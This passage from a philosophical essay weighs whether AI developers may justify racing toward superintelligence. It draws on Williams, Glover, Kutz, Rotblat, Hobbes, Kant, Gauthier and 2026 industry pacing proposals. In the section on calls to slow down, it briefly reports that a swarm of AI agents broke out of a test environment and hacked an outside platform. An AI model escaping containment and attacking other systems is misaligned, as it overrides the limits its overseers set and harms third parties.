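Williams's other example is more favorable to the argument. Jim arrives in a South American town where a captain is about to have twenty captives shot. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thinks Jim may be right to shoot, but rejects the utilitarian claim that this is obvious. The captives are begging Jim to accept, because the offer gives each of them a far better chance of living. If joining the race really cut everyone's risk from 20% to 18%, each person would also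 have a reason to want the careful developer to join, and a contractualist who compares ex ante complaints would find no complaint against it. But the captives can see for themselves that they are about to be shot, while the public has to take the developer's word for *d*.

### If everyone used the same excuse

Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, warns that the excuse "someone else would do it anyway" would also permit working as a hired killer or as a torturer for a brutal police force, since somebody else will always take the job. Hardly anyone accepts the excuse in those cases, yet consequentialists have trouble explaining why it should be rejected.

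Asking what would happen if everyone did the same doesn't help much, for a reason Glover credits to David Lyons. A scientist who takes the weapons job is acting on a rule like "take the job if an equally qualified person would take it otherwise", not "work on chemical weapons". If everybody followed the conditional rule, the results would be no worse than if only this scientist did.

Glover, who defends consequentialism, answers the argument by pointing to side effects. The scientist could be doing useful research instead. If colleagues respect him, taking the job would make the work more respectable, and refusing on principle would slightly discredit it. If he took the job planning to do it badly, years of pretending could make him less honest in the rest of his life. Glover admits that these effects don't always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects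 might be justified in taking the job. Few leading AI researchers are in that position, since they have other offers and other useful work to do.

People also excuse themselves by saying that their part is too small to matter. Glover imagines a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans. In the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's lunch. In the second, each takes a single bean from every bowl, so no bandit makes a difference that any villager would notice, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm.

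If a company's 5,000 employees (an invented figure) together added one percentage point to the risk of extinction, each employee's share would be two in a million. With eight billion people at risk, that is 16,000 expected deaths per employee. Even a tiny share of the risk can therefore be serious, though this doesn't prove that any of them should resign, because the company may also reduce other risks.

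Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, rejected dividing a harm into shares and looked instead at what a group does together. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him, each can truthfully say that he made no difference. Parfit held that they harmed the man together, because he would have lived if both had acted differently. Two equally careless AI developers are in the same position. Each can be right that somebody else would build the system, even if nobody would build it were they all to refrain. This reasoning doesn't count against a developer that makes people safer by joining, but a developer that merely makes no difference can't use that as an excuse.

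### Complicity

Employees need separate treatment because they work on a shared project that none of them controls. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, says most people grow up assuming that they are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it, and only if they could have controlled whether it happened. Christopher Kutz (2000), in *Complicity*, rejects both assumptions when people intentionally act together. He discusses the 1945 firebombing of Dresden, in which thousands of airmen took part and no single airman's absence would have saved the city. Kutz holds each of them accountable for what they did together, because each chose to take part.

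Kutz treats joint action differently from harm that people cause without coordinating, as when many drivers pollute the air. Rival AI companies are closer to the drivers, so Anthropic isn't complicit in what OpenAI does merely because both are racing. But the staff of one company do act together. In another of Kutz's examples, someone helps to design a car that the manufacturer knowingly sells with a dangerous fuel system. Nobody at the car company wants a fire, just as nobody at an AI company wants a catastrophe, but both groups know about the danger and work on the product anyway.

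Safety researchers are a hard case. An engineer who makes the fuel tank somewhat stronger may save lives, but she may also help the company sell a car that it should have withdrawn. On Kutz's view, she is accountable for her part in the whole project, including the sale. But being accountable for a project is bad only if the project is wrong. If an AI developer really does lower the total risk, its employees share the credit. Kutz's argument rules out one defence for an employee, that the company would have done the same without her.

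### When the rival isn't racing

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. *Leaving the Manhattan Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes his 1985 account of how he convinced himself to join. He reasoned that only the threat of retaliation could stop the Germans from using a bomb, and he never imagined that his own side would use one.

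Rotblat went to Los Alamos early in 1944. According to The New York Review of Books, he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say at a dinner that its real purpose was to keep the Russians in check. This shocked Rotblat, but he stayed because, as he explains in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he still couldn't rule out the Germans finding a shortcut to a bomb. When he learned late in 1944 that they had given up their bomb project, he resigned and went back to England. The Nuclear Museum describes him as the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons.

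In an essay reposted as *Joseph Rotblat on the Development of Nuclear Weapons*, Rotblat says that he no longer had any purpose in being at Los Alamos, and recalls why others stayed. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and a few agreed with him but feared for their careers. Only the argument about Japan was a moral reason to continue, and it was new, since the scientists had joined to deter Germany from using an atomic bomb and were now building one to use against Japan, which had none.

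Somebody who does dangerous work because of a rival therefore has to find out what the rival is doing. The Allies set up an intelligence mission, Alsos, to learn how far the Germans had got. An AI developer that cites China should be equally eager to know whether China is trying to reach superintelligence first. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues found this far from clear. If China isn't trying to get there first, the developer should slow down or say openly that it has a different reason for continuing. Rotblat's example is a weaker argument against a company that cites other American companies, since they plainly are racing.

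A developer also has to think about what it will leave behind. Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* observes that a weapon's design outlasts the emergency that justified it, and that the designer can't control who uses it later. The same is true of methods for building AI. Even if a developer stops once its rival drops out, it can't take back what it has published or what its former employees know.

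### What a person of good character would do

Virtue ethicists would also ask why a developer finds the replaceability argument convincing. It lets ambitious people do what they already wanted to do and feel that they are acting responsibly. That is a reason to check the argument's premises more carefully than usual, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Williams connected George's case with integrity. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) distinguishes this objection from his complaint that utilitarianism makes people responsible for what others do. George has built his life around certain commitments, and utilitarianism requires him to drop them whenever other people's plans change which action would do the most good. Glover answers that such concern for one's own integrity can be selfish. He retells a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* in which an angel uses an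 onion to pull a wicked old woman out of a lake of fire. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks. A person who refuses to do wrong herself while others die as a result is a little like the old woman.

Glover is right about people who care mainly about their own purity, but integrity can also mean acting in line with the reasons one gives. Someone who races only because her rivals do should welcome anything that would let her stop. By this standard, Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down counts in his favour, as does letting in outside evaluators before anyone required it. Dropping the pledge to halt counts against Anthropic. It is also easier to propose a slowdown when one is ahead. Karpf grants for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine, but still thinks it unwise to entrust him with so much power.

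Aristotle places courage between cowardice and rashness. It mostly means facing danger to oneself for a good end, so an executive isn't brave merely for accepting a risk that falls on eight billion other people. It would take more courage to delay a launch and explain to investors why a competitor launched first.

The argument works only for developers that are more careful than their rivals, and most people would put themselves in that group, so hubris is a particular danger. Suppose that joining the race would do more harm than good, and that ten groups estimate the effect independently. If each has a 20% chance of wrongly deciding to join, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Bostrom and two co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse. The groups that join will tend to be those that most underestimated the harm or most overrated themselves. A founder who notices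 that many thoughtful people considered the same choice and stayed out should therefore trust her own estimate less.

Money makes an honest estimate harder. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Even so, its staff may still see the danger. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, as saying that more senior AI employees tend to be more concerned. Staff are more likely to deceive themselves about rivals, or about *d*, because such beliefs are hard to prove wrong. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead.

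Aristotle thought that the virtues need practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and act on it. In *Technology and the Virtues*, Shannon Vallor (2016) adapts this idea to an age when nobody can foresee what new technologies will do. She draws on Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ethics to describe twelve virtues, including honesty, self-control, humility, justice and courage. For her, humility includes giving up the blind faith that new technology always leads to human mastery, and courage includes fearing and hoping for the right things.

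Vallor's account of humility applies directly to one disagreement about Anthropic. Amodei writes of the risks that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Amodei is surely right that the risk depends on what developers do. But a humble developer would add that it doesn't yet know which choices would make superintelligence safe, or whether it will find out in time.

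Good character can only do so much here. People acquire virtues through years of practice, and a race may leave them only months. A wise and honest chief executive can still lose to a reckless one, and outsiders can't reliably tell the two apart from their statements. Virtue ethics also doesn't provide a value for *d*. It is more useful for identifying who is likely to estimate *d* honestly and what a decent person does after learning that the estimate was wrong.

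### Leaving and staying

Coxon was a 27-year-old researcher who worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Common Dreams, quoting the Wall Street Journal, reports that he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. He found its efforts earnest, but resigned after four months and left the industry. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the safety work inadequate given the pressure on the companies, where researchers see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

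Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he was worried about what competitive pressure would lead to. He left the company two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. That makes it hard to accuse him of promoting Anthropic, though he still owns shares in OpenAI.

Anthropic can presumably find another pretraining researcher, so Coxon's departure probably had little direct effect on AI progress. The side effects that Glover described were much larger. Williams had pointed out that George's decision wasn't public enough to influence anybody, whereas Coxon's announcement had over 115 million views within about a day. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he also called on other staff to rethink their work. Later resignations will probably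 attract less attention, but Glover thought that each such act can also make the next one easier.

Colleagues who stayed often shared Coxon's fears. In a TIME interview that The Bhutanese reprinted as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he describes an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people accept that the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as they can. This is the weakest reason to stay, because people who rely on it assume the first premise without asking whether the company lowers the risk or adds to it. A pretraining researcher who makes her own work safe may still be speeding up the race.

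Hubinger has a better reason to stay. He agrees with Coxon about the danger, believes Anthropic is trying its best, and leads research on the problem that could kill everyone. If he left, his replacement might be less able or less worried. Safety researchers can therefore defend staying more easily than people who make models more capable, provided their safety work changes what the company does and doesn't just make its launches look responsible.

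People who stay can still object. Leo Szilard, who did more than almost anyone to start work on the atomic bomb, stayed on the project and in July 1945 organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender, though it had no effect. BetaKit's *Are AI labs “gambling with our lives”?* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in the summer of 2026 to pace development. Staff who can speak this openly have a stronger case for staying than those who can't. Coxon says in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than they do in private. People who do that withhold information the public needs to judge their argument.

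Rotblat also knew what would make him leave. His reason for working on the bomb depended on a fact about Germany, and he left when that fact changed. An employee who stays because her company is the careful one could decide in advance what would show that it no longer is, such as a launch after a failed safety test, and tell a colleague who will hold her to it. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. But the company has withdrawn its formal pledge to halt, so its employees can't rely on it to tell them when that point has come.

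## What rival developers and states owe one another

A developer that stops alone may only hand the lead to somebody less careful. Several companies say this and add that they would gladly slow down if their rivals did. The offer can be sincere and still change nothing, because each company may wait forever for the others. It helps to separate three duties:

1. Unilateral restraint: a developer should hold back whatever its rivals do.
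2. Conditional restraint: it should hold back if its rivals do.
3. The joint duty: it should help create the conditions in which everyone can hold back.

Someone who promises to stop drinking when her friends do, but keeps buying everyone drinks, is neglecting their joint duty to stop, even though she hasn't broken her promise.

### Restraint without security

Thomas Hobbes thought in *Leviathan* (1651) that laws of nature, such as seeking peace and keeping agreements, always bind people in conscience, even when no government protects them. This means that people must always want these laws to be followed, but they have to act on them only when they have enough assurance that others will too. Someone who kept every promise when nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others".

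This seems to excuse a developer whose rivals won't stop. But Hobbes also says that people must seek peace wherever they have some hope of it, and that anyone who has security and still won't obey is seeking war. So the developer may keep going, but it must look for a way out and take it. Hobbes's excuse also rests on self-preservation, but a company that falls behind loses money and influence, while its racing endangers people who were never its rivals.

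In 1785, Immanuel Kant proposed testing a principle by asking whether a person could will that everyone act on it. "I will skip precautions to get ahead" fails this test, because nobody would get ahead if everyone skipped them. "I will hold back if my rivals do" does better, but two developers who follow it can keep racing, each waiting for the other to stop first. Kant also thought that a moral law still binds someone who can't count on others to obey it, which supports unilateral restraint.

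Kant's political writing is closer to Hobbes. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he says that nobody has to leave another person's possessions alone without assurance that the other will do the same. He concludes that people who can't avoid each other must set up common laws, which is a version of the joint duty.

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, uses the Golden Rule and Kant's test to object to a plan in which careful companies race to build a lead and then use it to work on safety. He thinks this amounts to the same thing as openly nationalist plans to win, since in both cases people accelerate because they believe they are the good guys. He borrows a distinction between weapons that work better for people who are right, such as logical argument, and weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Speed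 seems to be the second kind, and may even favour the careless.

A defender of the plan could propose the rule "race only if you really are safer than your rivals". This rule would do little harm if all competitors judged correctly whether they were safer, so Buterin's objection depends on their being bad at judging this, which seems a safe assumption.

David Gauthier tried to show in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that conditional restraint is rational even for self-interested people. His "constrained maximiser" cooperates with those she expects to cooperate, although she could gain by cheating them, as long as she expects to do better than if nobody cooperated. In the earlier example where a catastrophe cost each developer 20, the payoffs were 6 each if both held back, 3 each if both raced, and −11 for holding back alone. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, a constrained maximiser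 holds back when

6*p* − 11(1 − *p*) > 3

so she must be more than about 82% sure of her rival. An ordinary maximiser would race even if she were certain, because racing alone pays 9.

Constrained maximisers, who cooperate with those they expect to cooperate in return, do well only if they can recognise one another. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can read their intentions imperfectly but better than by guessing. A company's intentions are harder to read than a neighbour's, so a company that wants its rivals to cooperate has a reason to let outsiders inspect its work. Gauthier's theory gives no reason to hold back against a rival that will certainly race.

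### Doing a fair share

A developer may accept that everyone should slow down while its rivals refuse to. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), Liam Murphy argues that people don't have to sacrifice more to help others than they would if everyone did their part. To use invented figures, suppose every developer ought to wait 90 days before using a new model for further AI research, and each day of waiting sets a developer back six times as much when rivals don't wait. On this view, a developer waiting alone would owe only about 15 days.

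But Murphy's principle covers duties to help people, not duties to avoid harming them. A factory has no right to pour more poison into a river just because the factories upstream do. If racing wrongs the people it endangers, as the deontological argument holds, a developer that slows down is avoiding harm rather than giving aid, and it can't claim to have done its share after 15 days.

Under the rule consequentialism of Brad Hooker's *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), an act is wrong, whatever its own results, if it breaks the set of rules that would do the most good if about 90% of people in each new generation accepted them. The rule "don't build what you can't control" would surely do more good than "build it if you think someone else will".

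Critics say that following ideal rules when others ignore them can be disastrous, like disarming in front of an armed enemy. Hooker answers with a further rule, to prevent disaster even if that means breaking other rules. A developer with a reckless rival could appeal to this rule only if joining the race makes a catastrophe less likely, so it would still have to estimate how much risk it adds. Nearly every developer would claim the exception, so workable rules would need to define it narrowly, perhaps by requiring evidence that outsiders could check. The best set of rules would probably also include inspections and penalties, because about a tenth of people would still reject the rules.

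### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world had no tools for slowing everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

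The statement contains no call yet for anyone to slow down, so it concerns the joint duty. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said it helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. This is useful in an assurance game, where restraint depends on trust. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved.

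That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Amodei published a three-step plan for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the improvement of frontier AI without stopping it. He cited the incident and the recent acceleration of AI as his reasons. Whatever its rivals did, Anthropic committed to the first step, which is to let outside evaluators work inside the company, as supervisors already do at banks. Amodei considers this access the key to verifying any later promise. The remaining steps need the cooperation of others. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with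 authoritarian ones.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Karpf reports that Altman and Musk responded favourably. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) notes that OpenAI made the same commitment on evaluators, though other technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety themselves. Google agreed too, as Hassabis's earlier support for a joint pause had suggested.

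Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither will slow down without some assurance about the other. Investors make slowing down harder. AI stocks fell that week, while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Altman said OpenAI would delay its sale for the sake of safety.

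The US government was the obvious candidate to provide the assurance. Two days after the executives called for a slowdown, Trump rejected the idea and described the people asking for it as a negative force (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On 29 September, he and the heads or representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

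*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's terms. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that his adviser David Sacks treated it as companies accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start".

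Regular meetings could build trust, and shared auditing standards would make companies easier to compare. But the accord does not limit how fast any company develops AI. A company that breaks it also faces no penalty, and Hobbes argued that agreements are only words without force to back them.

### What the companies have promised to do

In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous training or releases. Companies would also have to wait, initially 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.

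Anthropic will wait 14 days, and it has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) adds that evaluators at METR have published a finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Rivals and governments need this kind of information, but a company has little reason to volunteer it.

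In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates how long such measures would delay AI progress. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If the wait were 14 days throughout, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Postponing the pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates this. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

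Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing. He calculates that even if six more generations of models separate Anthropic from losing control, the 14-day waits add up to 84 days. He thinks that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay or avoid it. Fourteen days is close to the fair share in the invented example above, so Murphy's principle might excuse Anthropic if slowing down were a form of charity. Häggström clearly thinks it isn't, and anyone who accepts the argument from rights should agree.

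Companies' safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards they require, have also made restraint depend on what rivals do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it could lower its safeguards if it confirmed that another developer had released a comparably dangerous system without such safeguards. It would do so only if this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause, because Anthropic reasoned that its contribution to the risk would then be small. If it used the clause, the company promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it separated what it would do regardless of others from what it recommended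 for the whole industry.

OpenAI's condition that it stay safer than the rival is sensible, because it stops two companies with the same clause from lowering their safety standards step by step in response to each other. But one reckless developer can still lower the standard for everyone. A company that excuses itself by saying its own contribution would be small makes the same mistake as Parfit's two gunmen, since each careless company could point to the other. Anthropic's promise to lobby for regulation was the better part of its clause, because it at least addressed the duty that developers share.

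### Whether to stop first

In autumn 2026, the writer Scott Alexander attacked a position he called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Its supporters hold that careful companies and countries should stop even if others continue, and that their employees should quit. Alexander favours a global pause but doubts it will happen. If it doesn't, he wants the most careful companies to lead, and he thinks SURA would remove them.

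In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls this Alexander's strongest point. He agrees that the world as a whole should prepare for both possibilities, but doesn't think every person or company has to. He also expects moderate versions of SURA to help even without a global pause, partly because resignations draw attention to the danger.

Irving (2026) makes a less drastic proposal in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. A leading company would announce that it had stopped research on making models more capable, and move the staff to safety work and products. If others didn't follow, it would resume the research. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with rivals, and adjust the terms as others joined.

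This plan would break the deadlock between two developers each waiting for the other. It resembles tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player, which won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980. A short pause also tests whether rivals meant what they said in September. Irving admits that the company must promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing, and that companies rarely do this. A company under pressure might also decide too quickly that nobody is following. It could reduce this risk by announcing in advance how long it will wait and what would count as following.

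Nate Soares isn't certain what a company should do if it is safer than its competitors. But he writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) that anyone who takes on building superintelligence has "an even greater responsibility" to do everything possible to change the circumstances. He complains that when a television interviewer asked Amodei whether AI could kill everyone, Amodei changed the subject. Amodei has written two long essays about the danger and called for laws that would bind his own company, but voters won't accept the sacrifices that restraint requires if the people who know most sound relaxed on television.

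Developers also have the least excuse for neglecting the joint duty. Hobbes's lack of security, Murphy's fair-share principle and the fear of a reckless winner are reasons not to stop alone, but they don't justify opposing inspections, playing down the danger or lobbying against rules that would bind every company equally.

### Whether anyone could check

A common objection to any agreement is that nobody could verify it. Verification doesn't have to be perfect, though. Suppose a developer is 60% sure that its rival will honour an agreement, which is below the 82% that Gauthier's reasoning required. Suppose also that inspectors would catch a cheat 80% of the time and never accuse an honest company. If they find nothing, the chance that the rival is honest rises to

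0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 88%

which is enough. Inspectors who caught only half of all cheats would raise it to 75%, which isn't. In this example, they need to catch a little over two-thirds. The prospect of getting caught would also deter some cheating.

Past arms control shows that verification depends on what there is to inspect. In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos from satellites. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after signing it. AI falls somewhere between the two. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use a great deal of power and specialised chips from very few suppliers, but a better training method can be stored on a laptop. Inspections would also have to be quick, because during an intelligence explosion a few months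 of undetected cheating could give a developer or state a huge lead.

Proposals differ on what inspectors should look for. Under one popular proposal, a company must convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to approve, and companies would carry on as before, but with official approval. The proposal may also lead companies to slow down too late, like a driver who plans to stop just before a cliff. Lifland prefers caps on the computing power companies use for AI research. A cap is easier to check because nobody has to prove that a system is safe, but it slows harmless research as well as dangerous research.

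### Whether China would comply

Amodei fears that an authoritarian state will develop powerful AI first, so he wants to keep export controls on chips while seeking coordination with China. In his commentary on Amodei's second essay, Mowshowitz agrees that America has other ways to slow China down and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

That answers the objection if the delay lasts only months. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so China would have to take part. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if China's leaders seemed determined to race whatever happened, and then as slowly as possible without losing to them.

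So far nobody has tested the prediction that China would refuse a slowdown by making it a serious offer. A state should make such an offer before claiming that its rival won't comply. The two governments did take a small step in September, when the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But Chinese officials have reason for doubt too, since they would be negotiating with a president who had just dismissed a slowdown.

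If China really refused, Hobbes and Gauthier would let the United States continue. Kant's test would be harder to satisfy, and Hooker's rule about disasters would allow it only if continuing made a catastrophe less likely than stopping. Even then, the United States wouldn't have to go at full speed. A rival months behind justifies staying ahead, but not skipping every precaution.

### Who gains and who waits

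Karpf questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and history supports his doubt. When competitors agree to slow down, customers usually suffer, which is why competition law restricts such agreements. Expensive audits are also harder for a start-up to bear than for Anthropic.

The danger of entrenching today's leaders depends on the rule, however. A speed limit that applies only to the most capable models lets other companies catch up, while a licence that only rich companies can afford helps the leaders stay ahead. Amodei's proposals are mixed. He would let states pass stricter laws in most areas and would still allow lawsuits against companies that comply, which a company seeking protection would be unlikely to concede. But he also wants coordination to avoid sacrificing "commercial advantage", which mainly matters to those who already have it. A government agency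 should set the limits, and people outside the companies should have a say in them.

People whom AI might have saved will also die during a delay, though on many of Bostrom's assumptions, waiting some years still raises life expectancy. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) also worries that a pause would never end. On this account, enormous investment drives AI progress, and investors who are scared off won't easily come back. A pause would then lead to an "AI winter", a long period of little funding and slow progress.

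Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds it hard to understand the fear that AI development, once paused, would never resume. She compares it to a burning man refusing to let anyone put out the fire in case he can never get warm again. People won't forget a technology this valuable. Grace seems right about "never", but a funding slump could easily last ten years, which would matter a great deal to people who are old or ill now. The evidence on investors is mixed. AI stocks dropped when the executives called for a slowdown, yet Anthropic held a record share sale two months later. Neither event shows what a real halt would do. Pacing carries less of this risk than a full pause because companies keep training and selling models.

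The delay also has to be used to make AI safer. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones available, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) likewise treats restraint as one of three things that safe development needs, along with progress on safety and the ability to measure risk. An agreement that slowed development without funding safety research would have most of the drawbacks of delay and lose much of the benefit.

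### Treaties and existing law

In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares leads, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, far less than today's leading models need. Owners of more than about sixteen top-end chips would have to register them and accept monitoring. Members would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations easier to hide. The researchers think the plan is technically workable but concede that the political will doesn't exist.

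Amodei's third step would require much less of states and be easier to start, but it doesn't specify the limits and keeps the two countries competing over chips. The draft treaty would remove the reason to race, but it would require intrusive inspections and halt work that might have been safe. Which is better depends largely on how long alignment will take. If a year or two is enough, as Amodei hopes, limits among American companies might be mostly sufficient. If Lifland is right that it needs many years, only something closer to the treaty would help. Governments can begin before settling that question, because chip registration and ways of checking how chips are used would be useful for either plan.

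*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI, even without a new treaty. It bases this duty on the precautionary principle, which it treats as a general principle of international law, and on the right to life in human rights law, which requires governments to protect people from foreseeable threats as well as not to kill them. In July 2025, the International Court of Justice strengthened a similar argument about the climate when it advised that states must take reasonable care to prevent significant harm to it, including by regulating private companies.

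Lawyers still dispute whether precaution has that status, and experts agree much less about AI than about the climate. The court's opinion isn't binding, and no court could force the United States or China to comply. But if the duty exists, a government can't refuse to protect its own people's lives until another government protects theirs. It would have to make a reasonable effort rather than guarantee success, so it might meet the duty by requiring independent tests, giving an agency the power to stop a dangerous training run and negotiating in good faith. An accord that leaves six companies to police themselves would probably not be enough.

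## Whether a large enough danger changes the weight of other values

A government that took seriously its duty to protect people from AI might have to close laboratories, read companies' private records or threaten another state. Officials normally need very good reasons to do such things. One reason they could give is that the danger is too large for ordinary moral rules. Developers who want to race can say the same when they expose everyone to risk. People who talk this way may mean any of three things:

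1. Values keep the weight they always had, but new facts change what they recommend.
2. Constraints, such as the rule against killing innocent people, give way once enough is at stake.
3. Humanity's new powers call for a new basic principle.

People can accept that facts matter without giving up any of their principles. The claim about constraints is much bolder because, if true, it changes what people may do to one another. A new basic principle could change the foundations of morality.

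### Old values and new facts

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, look for advice that people with very different values could all use. They ask how the special circumstances of superintelligence should change the emphasis someone gives to a goal such as safety, from *X* to *f*(*X*), without arguing about whether *X* was right. They call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point. Each point is a moral or political position, and its arrow shows which way someone who holds that position should move.

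Suppose two citizens live in a country of ten million people. One thinks the government should spend up to $1 million to prevent a death, and the other up to $10 million. A road safety programme would prevent 50 deaths, so they would support spending up to $50 million and $500 million on it, respectively. Another programme would cut the risk that everyone in the country dies by 0.1 percentage points. That prevents 10,000 deaths in expectation, so their limits rise to $10 billion and $100 billion. If *X* is a citizen's limit for the road programme, their limit for the second programme, *f*(*X*), is 200*X*. The two citizens still disagree by a factor of ten, and neither values a life more than before.

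Bostrom and his co-authors imagine a planner who cares mostly about people's wish for cheap meat and only a little about animals. Suppose ending factory farming would always cost $1 trillion a year, which is now 1% of a $100 trillion world economy. A planner willing to give up 2% of the economy for the animals would end factory farming today. One willing to give up only 0.1% would end it when the economy had grown tenfold, one willing to give up 0.01% would end it when the economy had grown a hundredfold, and one who didn't care at all would never end it. In a world made very rich by AI, how much people care about something cheap would therefore matter less than whether they care at all. They call the willingness to satisfy such values "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a tiny quantity.

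New facts can also undermine a rule without changing its purpose. A life sentence that is just for a prisoner with forty years left may be unjust if medicine lets him live another thousand. Scientists usually admire curiosity and publish what they find, but AI researchers may have to consider what others could do with their results before publishing them.

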